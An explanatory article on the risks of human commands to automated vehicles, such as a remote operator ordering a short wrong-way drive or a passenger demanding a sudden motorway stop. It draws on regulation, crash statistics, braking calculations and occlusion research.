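# Human commands that may endanger life on automated vehicles: wrong-way driving, sudden motorway stops and risk that depends on circumstances

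## Who can command an automated vehicle, and what they can ask

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver, but people can still tell it what to do. A passenger can ask it to stop, and an employee of the company that runs the fleet can send it a route around an obstacle. A command here means an instruction to do something the vehicle would not have done by itself. Some commands will probably hurt nobody but could still kill someone.

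A driverless taxi is stuck behind a broken-down lorry in a narrow street. The only way round is through a side street that is one-way in the other direction. An operator in a control centre sees an empty street on the camera feed and tells the taxi to drive 40 metres the wrong way. In another case, a driverless car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway when its passenger says "stop now" and gives no reason. Taken literally, the command is to brake to a halt in a live lane, which is a lane open to moving traffic, unlike the hard shoulder or a lay-by.

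An order to run down a pedestrian is different because the order itself is to cause harm, so nobody has to estimate the risk to see that the vehicle must not carry it out. An order to drive forty metres the wrong way may well end with the taxi back on its route and nobody hurt. Whether it ends in a head-on collision depends on whether a motorcyclist turns in at the far end, whether a cyclist comes out of a gateway, and how far the sensors reach past the parked vans. The camera feed may not show the operator these things. The vehicle may lack other facts, such as why a passenger has said "stop now". The words are the same whether the passenger smells smoke, has chest pains or has just noticed the right exit going by.

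### What the vehicle does by itself

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is switched on. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding paper on remote intervention, quotes the European Union's definition of the driving task, which covers operational and tactical functions. Operational functions, such as steering to stay in lane or braking for a hazard that has just emerged, take milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, accepting a gap in traffic or overtaking, take seconds. Choosing the destination is a strategic function and falls outside the driving task.

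Both examples belong to the tactical layer. A passenger who wants the car to stop within seconds is intervening in the driving, while one who changes the destination from the station to the airport is not. The French ministry puts the boundary at roughly ten or twenty seconds. An operator who orders a turn at the next junction to avoid a hazard about a hundred metres ahead is intervening in the driving, but skipping a stop because nobody wants to get off is part of running a bus service.

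*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE, sorts vehicles into six levels. Most regulators use this scale, and levels 3 and 4 are relevant here. At level 3, the ADS does all the driving, but a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over when it signals. At level 4, nobody has to take over, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains. Someone in a level 3 car can stop it by pressing the brake, while the passenger of a level 4 taxi can usually only ask it to stop.

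When an ADS cannot or should not continue, it brings the vehicle to a stopped state that engineers call the minimal risk condition. Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as last amended in May 2026, defines this as a standstill at the safest place possible, with the hazard lights on and due regard to the traffic. Some newer texts use "mitigated risk condition", including a May 2026 amendment to a United Nations draft listed in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The more cautious name is probably better because a vehicle can reach the condition in an unsafe spot, a case that SAE's *ADS* (2026) raises in a comment on the same draft.

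### The people who give commands

Here, "operator" means anyone who can give the ADS a driving instruction, whether a passenger, a remote assistant or a technical supervisor. Operators differ in what they can see, what training they have and what they are likely to want.

Passengers are the least predictable. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, lists their possible motives in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022). Passengers may want to stop because they have an attack of claustrophobia, fear another passenger, need to escape a cabin fire or want to block traffic deliberately. Others will try to make a stationary car move, because somebody is threatening them at a red light or because the only way out of a burning town leads through smoke that the ADS will not enter. Koopman thinks weighing every such request in advance is intractable.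 Human drivers make a choice and accept responsibility for it, but a driverless car may contain nobody who can do that. In Koopman's example, an eight-year-old should probably not be able to get out of a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid going to school. A fourteen-year-old might be mature enough to demand an emergency stop if the car is heading into flood water.

A remote assistant is a person elsewhere who advises the ADS or approves a manoeuvre but does not steer or brake. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, describes the job as giving guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023). The ADS typically sends a request for help when it encounters a situation it was not designed to handle. France treats the work as close enough to driving to require the assistant to hold a driving licence for the category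 of vehicle concerned.

German law created the role of technical supervisor, a natural person who may approve manoeuvres for a driverless vehicle and deactivate it. In practice, the work resembles remote assistance, but the supervisor also has statutory duties.

A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle from a distance. The British standards body's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) gives the remote driver authority to overrule the ADS and does not count remote driving as driving automation. German legislators have also kept the two separate. The 2021 rules for driverless vehicles provided for technical supervision but not remote driving, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The government then drafted a separate ordinance for vehicles steered by a person outside them, and the European Commission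 (2024) published the draft in English. A remote driver who takes the taxi up the one-way street is driving the wrong way himself, not giving a command, so his case raises mostly the same questions as that of a conventional driver.

A police officer at the scene can direct traffic but has no link to the software, so the French ministry does not count officers among the people who intervene remotely. The ADS has to detect the officer, recognise the signal and respond to it, much as a human driver would. If the officer instead telephones the control centre and an operator there passes the instruction on, the operator is responsible for it. The distinction matters in the one-way street because an officer who waves the taxi in may have stopped the traffic at the far end, which a remote assistant cannot do through a camera.

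The vocabulary for remote functions is still unsettled. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft regulation on automated driving systems (ADS), No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were meant to have the same meaning. Both would cover support with tactical functions while the ADS continues to perform the entire driving task.

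### The forms of command

It is easy to assume that whoever gives the order is driving. For four of the five forms that assumption is wrong.

| Form of command | In the two examples | Who drives while the vehicle carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The assistant reports that the side street is clear | The ADS |
| Approval of a proposed manoeuvre | The ADS proposes the 40 metres and the assistant agrees | The ADS |
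| Prescribed manoeuvre | The assistant chooses the 40 metres and sends the path | The ADS |
| Stop or deactivation | The passenger says "stop now" or presses a button | The ADS until the vehicle stands still, then nobody |
| Direct takeover | A remote driver steers through the side street; a level 3 user brakes on the motorway | The human |

Advice, which looks like the mildest of these, can do as much damage when it is wrong as a wrong order. The error may also be harder to catch, because the ADS then plans its own manoeuvre on a false premise. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the American robotaxi company's remote help largely as questions and answers, with the vehicle in control throughout. The consortium's list of remote assistance tasks, which the French ministry reproduces, includes telling the ADS what an unknown object is. The ministry also worries that an operator who turns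 or zooms a camera that the ADS also relies on could bias what the ADS perceives. One solution it considers is to permit such adjustments only while the vehicle is stationary.

When a human gives an approval, the ADS has already worked out a path it can follow and needs only the human's permission. European rules restrict when this may happen. In FAME's *On-board operator* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, the operator confirms a proposed manoeuvre while the vehicle is at a standstill. After an emergency stop, the same operator may ask the ADS to creep to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, the 40 metres of the one-way street would take 24 seconds, and a car entering from the other end at 30 km/h would cover 200 metres in that time. Driving slowly makes a collision less violent but gives other traffic more time to arrive.

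The prescribed manoeuvre is the hardest to classify. French law lets a remote operator instruct the system to perform, modify or interrupt a manoeuvre, and the ministry distinguishes this from a "pure command". The ADS must carry out the instruction while keeping people safe, and it remains responsible for how it does so. The ministry also accepts that an instruction can override what the system was about to do without making the operator the driver. These two positions are compatible for a detour round roadworks, but they conflict in the one-way street, because the operator is setting aside a safety rule while the ADS remains responsible for people's safety.

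The industry definitions do not resolve this tension. The consortium's list allows a remote assistant to modify specific driving policies temporarily, and permission to pass a no-entry sign appears to be such a modification. Yet BSI (2023) excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance, and Koopman, in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, reads the consortium's text as leaving full responsibility for safe operation with the vehicle. The definitions establish who is driving, but are much less clear about who is responsible for a bad decision to go the wrong way when the ADS drives well.

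Stopping or deactivating a driverless vehicle is less abrupt than it sounds. Under the German Road Traffic Act, the vehicle must bring itself to the minimal risk condition when somebody deactivates it, so it keeps driving itself for at least some seconds. Passengers can also deactivate it, because a Bundestag amendment added vehicle occupants to a clause that had named only the technical supervisor.

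The French ministry describes a more conditional arrangement, from a draft decree on urban shuttles. A passenger presses a button or pulls a handle, and the request goes to the operator. If the shuttle is in a station or just leaving one, it stops at once. Elsewhere it stops as soon as it can do so with minimal risk, and within 30 seconds at most, unless the operator acknowledges the request first, which cancels the automatic stop. Passengers can order no other action directly. The decree concerns shuttles, not motorway cars, but a car at 120 km/h travels a kilometre in 30 seconds, which might be enough to reach a hard shoulder or an exit.

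In a direct takeover, the human drives the vehicle. Under the German act, the person who activates a level 3 function is legally the driver even while the ADS steers. That person may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take back control without delay.

### Risk, permission and decision

Somebody has to work out how large the risk of each command is. The average risk of wrong-way driving is little help, because the same 40 metres of road can be empty at four in the morning and full of children when school ends for the day. The consequences of refusing the command also matter. A taxi that does not take the side street stays behind the lorry, which may be only a nuisance or may stop an ambulance from getting past.

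Even a good estimate of the risk does not settle whether anyone may impose it. The cyclist at the far end of the one-way street has not agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the taxi's journey. Saving a passenger ten minutes and getting that passenger to hospital might justify different chances of killing the cyclist, or perhaps neither justifies any. Legality is a separate question, because a manoeuvre can be almost harmless and still illegal.

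It also matters whether the operator or the ADS decides, because the operator may know why the manoeuvre is urgent, while the ADS may detect a motorcycle that the operator's screen does not show. Human operators can also make mistakes, and the European approval rules, as the French ministry summarises them, require authorities to examine the remote operator's mistakes and misunderstandings as a source of risk. Some decisions cannot wait for a human. Koopman points out that remote staff are expensive and hard to provide in sufficient numbers, and that a passenger with an urgent request may wait dangerously long. Designers therefore have to decide some of these cases in advance, without knowing who the passenger will be or what will be behind the car.

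## What makes wrong-way driving and motorway stops deadly or harmless

Wrong-way crashes on fast roads are rare but unusually deadly. From 2014 to 2023, 4,164 fatal wrong-way crashes killed 5,730 people on divided highways in the United States, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fatal Wrong-Way Crashes on Divided Highways, United States, 2014–2023* (2026). The yearly number of fatal wrong-way crashes rose from 278 to 520, and their share of all fatal crashes on those roads rose from 3.4% to 4.6%. In 2023 a fatal wrong-way crash killed 1.34 people on average, compared with roughly 1.1 for fatal crashes on divided highways in general.

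The foundation, a research charity, took its cases from a federal register of every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. It counted crashes on motorways, large urban through-roads and their ramps, and left out cars that had crossed the median by accident. The taxi's side street in the first example is too small to be included.

Wrong-way crashes are deadly mostly because they are head-on. More than 80% of those on high-speed roads are head-on, according to *Wrong-Way Crashes Claim Hundreds of Lives*, an article by the radio station New Jersey 101.5 on a federal study. The article also cites a 2012 Michigan study in which 22% of wrong-way collisions were fatal, compared with 0.3% of all highway accidents. These percentages describe how bad a collision is once it happens, but not how often a wrong-way drive ends in one.

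### Who drives the wrong way

The US federal accident investigation agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), named driver impairment, mainly from alcohol, among the safety issues in its 2012 study *Wrong-Way Driving*. The NTSB's slides on the study cover six crashes that killed eight people, and list the wrong-way drivers' blood alcohol as 0.18 g/dl or more, over twice the usual legal limit.

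The newer figures show a similar pattern. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety compared 4,176 wrong-way drivers with the 5,051 right-way drivers they hit, and with 35,515 right-way drivers who were in fatal crashes of any kind on similar roads but had done nothing to cause them. About 70% of the wrong-way drivers had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 g/dl or more, the legal limit in every state but Utah, though the foundation had to estimate the level statistically where police had not tested. Above 0.12 g/dl, the odds of being the wrong-way driver were 83 times those of a sober driver in the first comparison and 72 times in the second. The odds for people over 80 were about 20 times those for drivers in their fifties. About 86% of wrong-way drivers were alone, and the odds were about 70% lower for drivers with one passenger, perhaps because a passenger notices the signs.

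About 81% of the wrong-way drivers crashed in the dark, compared with 44% of the drivers in the larger comparison group. After adjustment for alcohol, age and other factors, darkness multiplied the odds by 2.4 and a rural location by 1.8.

These ratios mix two effects, so they don't measure the danger of driving the wrong way drunk or at night. Alcohol makes a driver more likely to turn up an exit ramp by mistake, and it makes him slower to notice and get out of the way. Only the second effect has a counterpart in the taxi, because the taxi enters the street on purpose. A register of fatal crashes cannot be used to separate the two effects, because it contains no wrong-way drives that ended harmlessly. Such drives do occur. Arizona, Texas and Florida report that more drivers have turned round by themselves since the states installed detection and warning systems.

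Wrong-way driving also endangers people other than the driver. In an earlier brief, on 3,885 deaths between 2010 and 2018, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that 52.8% of those killed were wrong-way drivers, 5.7% were their passengers and 41.1% were people in other vehicles. If the taxi is empty when the operator sends it up the street, everyone at risk is outside it.

### Vehicles stopped on English motorways

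England has unusually detailed figures on collisions with stopped vehicles because it turned some hard shoulders into live lanes and then had to defend doing so. The *2024 Road safety performance overview* from National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the motorways, gives rates for four road designs. The rates below are per hundred million vehicle miles for 2020 to 2024.

| Motorway design | Injury collisions with a stopped vehicle | People killed or seriously injured in them | Injury collisions among moving vehicles only | People killed or seriously injured in them |
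|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with hard shoulder | 0.17 | 0.10 | 4.50 | 1.24 |
| Controlled: hard shoulder and variable speed limits | 0.15 | 0.07 | 6.40 | 1.23 |
| Dynamic: hard shoulder opens to traffic at busy times | 0.18 | 0.05 | 6.04 | 1.13 |
| All lane running: emergency areas but no hard shoulder | 0.22 | 0.13 | 4.75 | 1.09 |

Motorways without a hard shoulder have more collisions of this type. The company's statistical tests give strong evidence that the 0.22 rate is higher than the rates on conventional and controlled motorways, but not that it is higher than the dynamic rate. The company could not run such tests on deaths and serious injuries because police forces have changed how they record severity. Earlier figures in National Highways' *Sunday Telegraph on stopped vehicles*, a reply to a newspaper, show the same difference, with stopped-vehicle collisions making up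 2.99% of the total on conventional motorways in 2016 to 2020 and 5.26% on those without a hard shoulder. Across all collisions, though, motorways without a hard shoulder do slightly better on deaths and serious injuries, at 1.22 against 1.34, because collisions that don't involve a stopped vehicle cause most of the harm on any motorway.

Collisions with stopped vehicles are also more severe than average. On motorways and major A-roads, they make up 4.1% of injury collisions but 7.2% of the people killed or seriously injured, so each kills or seriously injures about 1.8 times as many people, on average, as a collision between moving vehicles or with a barrier. A hard shoulder reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. According to National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake* (2024), one in 18 motorway deaths between 2018 and 2022 involved a vehicle entering, leaving or standing on a hard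 shoulder, while none involved an emergency area.

All these rates are calculated per distance driven. Someone who drives 20 miles on a motorway without a hard shoulder has about one chance in 23 million of an injury collision with a stopped vehicle on that trip. A passenger who says "stop now" needs to know the risk per stop. The trip figure is nearly useless to him because on almost all of those miles nobody stops.

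The third-year edition of National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake* reports that radar on the motorways without a hard shoulder was detecting about 1,900 stopped vehicles a month, or 22,800 a year. Applying the 2018 to 2022 collision rate to 2022 traffic gives about 27 injury collisions a year, or one for every 850 detected stops. The much lower 2024 rate gives about 14 collisions, or one in 1,600. The radar also counts cars that have reached an emergency area, which makes a live-lane stop look safer than it is, but it misses some stops, which makes one look more dangerous. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, but the risk is on the order of one in a thousand, far higher than one in 23 million.

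The fall in 2024 may be real or due to chance. There were about 14 collisions that year, so a few more would have visibly changed the rate, and National Highways draws no conclusion from the fall. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, expects no firm findings on the number and duration of live-lane stops before 2028 (*Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, 2026).

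### The car behind

When a vehicle stops suddenly, the car immediately behind may hit it while it is still braking, and later traffic may hit it once it is stationary in the lane. The English stopped-vehicle figures cover only collisions in which a vehicle was already stationary, so many crashes caused by hard braking will be counted in other categories.

Two cars are travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), one second apart, so the gap between them is 30.6 m. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop on dry tarmac. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

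During those 1.5 seconds the front car loses 12 m/s and the gap shrinks by 9 m, to 21.6 m. The driver behind is now braking too, but 2 m/s² less hard, so the speed difference keeps growing. If *s* is the time since he began to brake, the remaining gap in metres is

21.6 − 12*s* − *s*²

which reaches zero at *s* = 1.6 seconds. The cars collide 3.1 seconds after the first one began to brake. The front car is still doing about 21 km/h and the one behind 76 km/h, a difference of 55 km/h.

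If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, it has lost only 3 m/s by the time the driver behind reacts. That driver then brakes harder than the front car, and the gap never falls below 27 m. Other combinations give results in between.

| Front car brakes at | Gap | Reaction time of the driver behind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 1 s | 1.5 s | Collision at a difference of 55 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 1 s | 1.0 s | Collision at a difference of 47 km/h |
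| 8 m/s² | 2 s | 1.5 s | Collision at 25 km/h with a stationary car |
| 5 m/s² | 1 s | 1.5 s | The car behind stops about 30 cm short |
| 2 m/s² | 1 s | 1.5 s | No collision; closest gap 27 m |

If the driver behind reacts half a second sooner, the impact speed falls by only 8 km/h, and even a two-second gap is slightly too short. How hard the front car brakes matters more, and it is the only quantity in the table that the ADS controls. The ADS can also measure the gap behind it, but it cannot tell whether the driver there is looking at the road. A lorry that can brake at only 4 or 5 m/s² would need a longer gap than the car in the example.

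The calculation assumes a dry road and a driver who brakes as hard as necessary from the start. It also leaves out swerving, which may save him but endanger whoever comes next.

### Standing in the lane

Gentle braking gives the car behind time to slow down but still leaves a stationary vehicle on the motorway. From 110 km/h, braking at 2 m/s² stops the car in 15 seconds and 233 m. Every later driver in that lane has to recognise that it is not moving, and at the same speed needs 124 m to react and stop. This is easy on a straight road in daylight but may be impossible behind a van. If a driver is following a van two seconds behind and it swerves out 20 m before the stopped car, he first sees the car about 80 m ahead and hits it at a little over 80 km/h. A bend, a crest, fog or darkness without hazard lights can reduce how far ahead he sees by the same amount.

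Traffic density determines how many drivers face this test. At 1,500 vehicles an hour in one lane, a car arrives every 2.4 seconds, while at 60 an hour, in the middle of the night, one arrives every minute. But more traffic is not always more dangerous, because when the motorway is so full that it crawls, a stop only dents bumpers. In England, 23% of the casualties in rear-end shunts are killed or seriously injured, compared with 39% in head-on crashes, and National Highways attributes the lower figure to the many shunts that happen at low speed in queues. Dense traffic that is still moving fast is probably the most dangerous.

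Roadside warnings come too late for the first vehicles to reach a stopped car. The Office of Rail and Road reports that in tests at 25 sites in 2025, the English radar detected 85% of stopped vehicles and took 16.2 seconds on average to raise the alert. On one stretch of the M1, the average delay was 25 seconds. In 16.2 seconds, a car at 110 km/h covers almost 500 m, and in the dense lane just described, about seven vehicles would already have reached the spot.

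### Meeting traffic in the one-way street

The time two vehicles take to meet head-on is the distance at which they can first see each other divided by the sum of their speeds. On a narrow street with 60 m of visibility, two vehicles each driving at 30 km/h meet after 3.6 seconds. On a motorway with 200 m of visibility, a wrong-way car at 100 km/h and an oncoming car at 120 km/h meet after 3.3 seconds.

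The motorway situation is more dangerous than the one in the street, even though the time to collision is almost the same, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the two cars in the street need a combined 37 m to stop and come to rest 23 m apart. On the motorway they need a combined 249 m, and they collide at a combined 121 km/h even though both drivers react and brake as hard as in the street.

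The taxi in the side street can do better than either because it can choose its speed. At 20 km/h it covers the 40 metres in 7.2 seconds, and an oncoming car at 30 km/h travels 60 metres in that time. The taxi would therefore need a clear view for 60 metres beyond the far end to establish, before it starts, that it will meet nobody. At a lower speed it would have to see further. Parked vans or a corner will usually block that view.

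The taxi can also rely on stopping when something appears. If the ADS needs half a second to respond, the taxi can stop within about 5 m from 20 km/h. But it cannot shorten anyone else's stopping distance. A motorcyclist who turns into the street at 30 km/h, 15 m from the stopped taxi, needs 18 m to stop. Unless he steers round the taxi, he hits it at about 23 km/h, even though it has done everything right since entering the street.

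The chance that a car turns in during the 7.2 seconds depends on the time of day. If cars enter at random, the chance is 2% at an average of ten cars an hour and 33% at 200 an hour. Most of those encounters would end harmlessly, with the two vehicles facing each other and one of them reversing.

Pedestrians are a different problem because they do not have to enter the street at the far end. Someone crossing a one-way street may look only towards the legal traffic and step out in front of a vehicle coming from the other direction. If that happens 4 m ahead of the taxi, it cannot stop in time from 20 km/h, but it can from 10 km/h, where it needs 2 m. Driving at the lower speed therefore protects the pedestrian but doubles the time in which a motorcyclist can arrive. The better speed depends on which of them is more likely to appear in that street, which outside a school at home time is the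 pedestrian.

Cyclists may ride against the flow on some one-way streets. Residents and drivers there have a reason to look both ways, so they are slightly more likely to notice the taxi. But a driver who expects an oncoming bicycle leaves only enough room for a bicycle. The taxi may also come up behind a cyclist legally riding against the flow, in a gap too narrow for both, while another cyclist approaches from the front.

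### What an average rate leaves out

The average risk of wrong-way driving mostly reflects the drives that are both common and dangerous. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 wrong-way drives are by drunk or lost drivers on fast roads, each with a 2% chance of a fatal crash, and the other 100 are slow, deliberate manoeuvres in empty streets, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The average risk is 1.8%, which is nearly right for the first group but about 1,800 times too high for the second. More data of the same sort would make this average more precise but no more useful to the operator.

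The American statistics are similar, except that they lack even the total number of wrong-way drives. They describe people who mostly did not know they were going the wrong way, often at night and at motorway speed. The taxi tracks its direction, moves slowly and monitors traffic. All three differences lower its risk, but the crash data can't show by how much.

Wrong-way driving can be deadly even when alcohol isn't involved, so an operator would be wrong to assume that an automated vehicle faces little risk because it can't be drunk. About 20% of the wrong-way drivers in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety brief had no alcohol in their blood, which is some 840 people in fatal crashes over ten years. Many of them may have been old or confused, which an ADS is not, but the drivers coming towards them were mostly sober and driving correctly, and they still crashed. An oncoming driver is no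 better prepared for a taxi that drives the wrong way on purpose.

The English average of about one injury collision per thousand stops is also a poor guide to the risk of a particular stop. It comes largely from vehicles that stopped for reasons such as a breakdown, at all hours and in all densities of traffic, and it includes cars that rolled to a halt with hazard lights on. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² with another one second behind it is in far more danger than that average suggests, while a car that eases to a stop on an empty road at four in the morning is in less. Before obeying a command to stop, the vehicle can use its own sensors to measure most of the facts that separate these cases, such as the gap behind, the speed of the traffic and the distance at which others can see the car.

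## Estimating the risk of one command

To estimate the risk of a command, multiply three probabilities: that the vehicle meets someone while carrying it out, that the two collide if they meet, and that somebody dies if they collide. Suppose the taxi in the one-way street has a 5% chance of meeting someone, 1% of such meetings end in a collision, and 0.5% of those collisions kill. The risk is then

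0.05 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.0000025

or 2.5 in a million. All three numbers are invented, although about 26 vehicles an hour, entering at random while the taxi covers its 40 metres at 20 km/h, would produce the first.

Each probability must be conditional on the events before it. The 1% is the chance of a collision when a car meets a vehicle coming the wrong way. A figure for ordinary meetings between cars would be too low, because those drivers expect each other.

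A single product also does not show who is at risk. The next table splits the same 2.5 in a million among three kinds of road user, again with invented numbers.

| Whom the taxi meets | Chance of meeting | Chance of collision if they meet | Chance of death if they collide | Risk, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Motorcyclist or cyclist | 0.8% | 2% | 1% | 1.6 |
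| Pedestrian stepping out | 0.2% | 7% | 0.5% | 0.7 |

Cars account for 80% of the encounters but only 8% of the risk, so an operator who checks the far end of the street for cars and finds none has ruled out very little of the risk.

After the abrupt stop on a busy motorway, other vehicles are practically certain to reach the stationary car. At 1,500 vehicles an hour in the lane, 250 will reach it within ten minutes. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it and 5% of those collisions are fatal, the risk of a fatal collision is about 125 in a million, fifty times the risk on the side street. The risk also grows with every minute the car stands there, whereas the taxi leaves the side street after seven seconds.

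### The risk of the alternative

Refusing a command carries a risk too. The risk difference is the risk of obeying minus the risk of the best available alternative. If the taxi stays behind the broken-down lorry, another driver may run into it and cause a death, with a chance of, say, 0.5 in a million. The risk difference for the wrong-way drive is then 2 in a million.

If the lorry has broken down just past a blind bend, waiting may be more dangerous than driving the wrong way. Suppose 40 cars come round the bend over the next half hour, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the taxi, and 0.5% of those collisions are fatal. Waiting then carries a risk of 10 in a million. The risk difference is 2.5 − 10 = −7.5 in a million, so driving the wrong way is safer, even though it is illegal.

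That result holds only if there is no third option. If the taxi can pull into a gateway beside the lorry at a risk of 1 in a million, the wrong-way drive is again worse, by 1.5 in a million. An operator under pressure to clear a blocked road may well compare only the first two options.

### The command as evidence

An operator who sends the taxi up the street has usually looked at the street first, so the command is evidence that the street is clear. That evidence is weaker the more often the operator would give the same command when the street is occupied.

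If the street is occupied 5% of the time, 10,000 occasions include 500 occupied cases and 9,500 clear ones. The operator says "clear" in 99% of the clear cases (9,405) and in 10% of the occupied ones (50). The operator is therefore wrong in 50 of the 9,455 cases where they say "clear". That answer lowers the chance that the street is occupied from 5% to about 0.5%, and the risk of the drive from 2.5 to about 0.26 in a million.

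If the picture on the operator's screen is stale, he might say "clear" in 60% of the occupied cases. He would then be wrong 300 of the 9,705 times he says it, or about 3%, and the risk is about 1.5 in a million. He is as confident as before and gives the command in the same words.

The most important number is therefore how often the operator misses someone who is there. Excessive caution has little effect by comparison: an operator who says "clear" in only 70% of the clear cases, but still misses just 10% of the occupied ones, leaves the chance at 0.7%. The miss rate also changes from moment to moment, often for reasons that the vehicle can measure better than the operator. If the video arrives five seconds late, a car travelling at 30 km/h has moved 42 metres from where the operator sees it. An ADS that measures this delay can give the operator's answer less weight or ask for a new one.

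The operator may also be looking through the vehicle's own cameras. A van that hides a cyclist from the ADS then hides the cyclist from the operator too. The operator will say "clear" about as often whether or not the cyclist is there, so the answer gives the ADS no information about the cyclist. A second operator watching the same feed would not help, but a police officer at the far end would. No answer can account for vehicles that turn in after the operator has looked. If they make up 2 of the 5 percentage points, the chance of a meeting can't fall below 2%.

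Evidence can also arrive after the command. Suppose the ADS has a detector that reports a road user in 95% of occupied cases and 1% of clear ones. If it reports a motorcyclist after the operator has said "clear" on a fresh picture, the chance that someone is there rises from 0.5% to about 34%. With the stale picture, it rises to about 75%. Both figures assume that the operator and the detector make their mistakes independently. The operator is usually right, so his "clear" is a good reason to enter the street, but in both cases the taxi should stop once the detector reports someone.

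Deferring to the operator or a passenger makes more sense when that person knows something the vehicle cannot detect. Suppose an emergency occurs inside the car on one trip in 100,000, passengers say "stop now" in 90% of those emergencies, and they also say it on one ordinary trip in 1,000. The command then raises the chance of an emergency about 900-fold, to just under 1%. Ignoring it would be a mistake, but more than 99 in 100 such commands would still be given when there is no emergency, which is a good argument for asking the passenger what is wrong while the car begins to slow gently.

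Some experimental evidence supports treating instructions as safety information. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, gave a planning system passenger-style instructions that referred to things visible in the scene, and report that these suppressed rare but severe planning failures. In a separate test, giving a planner a general machine-made representation of the scene did not make its trajectories more accurate. A specific instruction, such as to stop beside a particular person, probably helps by ruling out some plans the system might otherwise choose.

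### What the vehicle cannot see

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls it "over defensive" to assume that a hidden area contains the worst possible road user. Under that assumption, a car beside a building could never pull out, because a fast enough vehicle might always be approaching behind the building. The paper instead proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for driving safely and for deciding who is responsible after a collision.

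RSS allows a vehicle to assume that hidden road users do not exceed a certain speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The vehicle may also disregard situations that could arise only if someone else had already driven improperly. Otherwise it must plan as if anyone could be in the hidden area.

Motorway driving shows why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need the second exception. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. To be safe from a stationary car hidden by the vehicle ahead, it would always have to stay at least 45 metres behind that vehicle, and drivers commonly follow more closely. RSS therefore lets the following car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it.

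A vehicle that assumes others will behave reasonably must not create an unreasonable situation itself, or brake harder than the maximum that others may assume. Both commands are hard to reconcile with these duties. The hard stop may exceed that maximum. In the one-way street, the taxi can't assume that a motorcyclist who turns in is looking out for a taxi coming the wrong way, even though it can assume that he will keep to a reasonable speed.

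Even moderate assumptions about hidden people make a vehicle very slow. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, calculated how fast a vehicle may approach a parked van if a pedestrian could step out from behind it. With reaction time *t*, braking *a* and distance *d* to the point of collision, the speed must stay below

√(*t*²*a*² + 2*ad*) − *ta*

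They assumed a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 6.5 m/s², which gives a limit of about 12 km/h at 4 metres from the point of collision and about 3 km/h at 1 metre. The limit applies as long as a pedestrian, assumed to walk at 1.6 m/s, could still get in front of the vehicle.

In the simulation, a vehicle had to pass three parked motorhomes with about 30 cm to spare. The stretch took 16.8 seconds with no allowance for hidden pedestrians, 29.1 seconds with the moderate assumptions, and 76 seconds with extreme ones, such as sprinting pedestrians and black ice. The moderate assumptions still would not protect a running child, since even young children can run at 10 km/h, twice the speed used in standard tests.

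Graubohm and colleagues also find RSS inconsistent on this point. Its developers say that slowing down for every possible hidden pedestrian is too defensive. Yet under one of their criteria, a vehicle is free of responsibility only if it was slower on average than the pedestrian between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision. Meeting this criterion may require driving below 10 km/h near parked vehicles before anyone has appeared. The standard IEEE 2846 (2022) also stresses the importance of assumptions about other road users, but Graubohm and colleagues think the public should help decide which assumptions are acceptable, because these determine how much risk pedestrians bear.

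### Slowing, creeping, asking and waiting

An ADS that slows early gains time to react and gives up little. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated a vehicle approaching a crest that might hide a stationary car. Their planner chooses the best speed for the likely case, an empty road, but considers only plans that let it stop if a car appears. It slowed down in advance. The same planner without an allowance for hidden vehicles could not stop in time. A third version, with an added safety check, drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a car.

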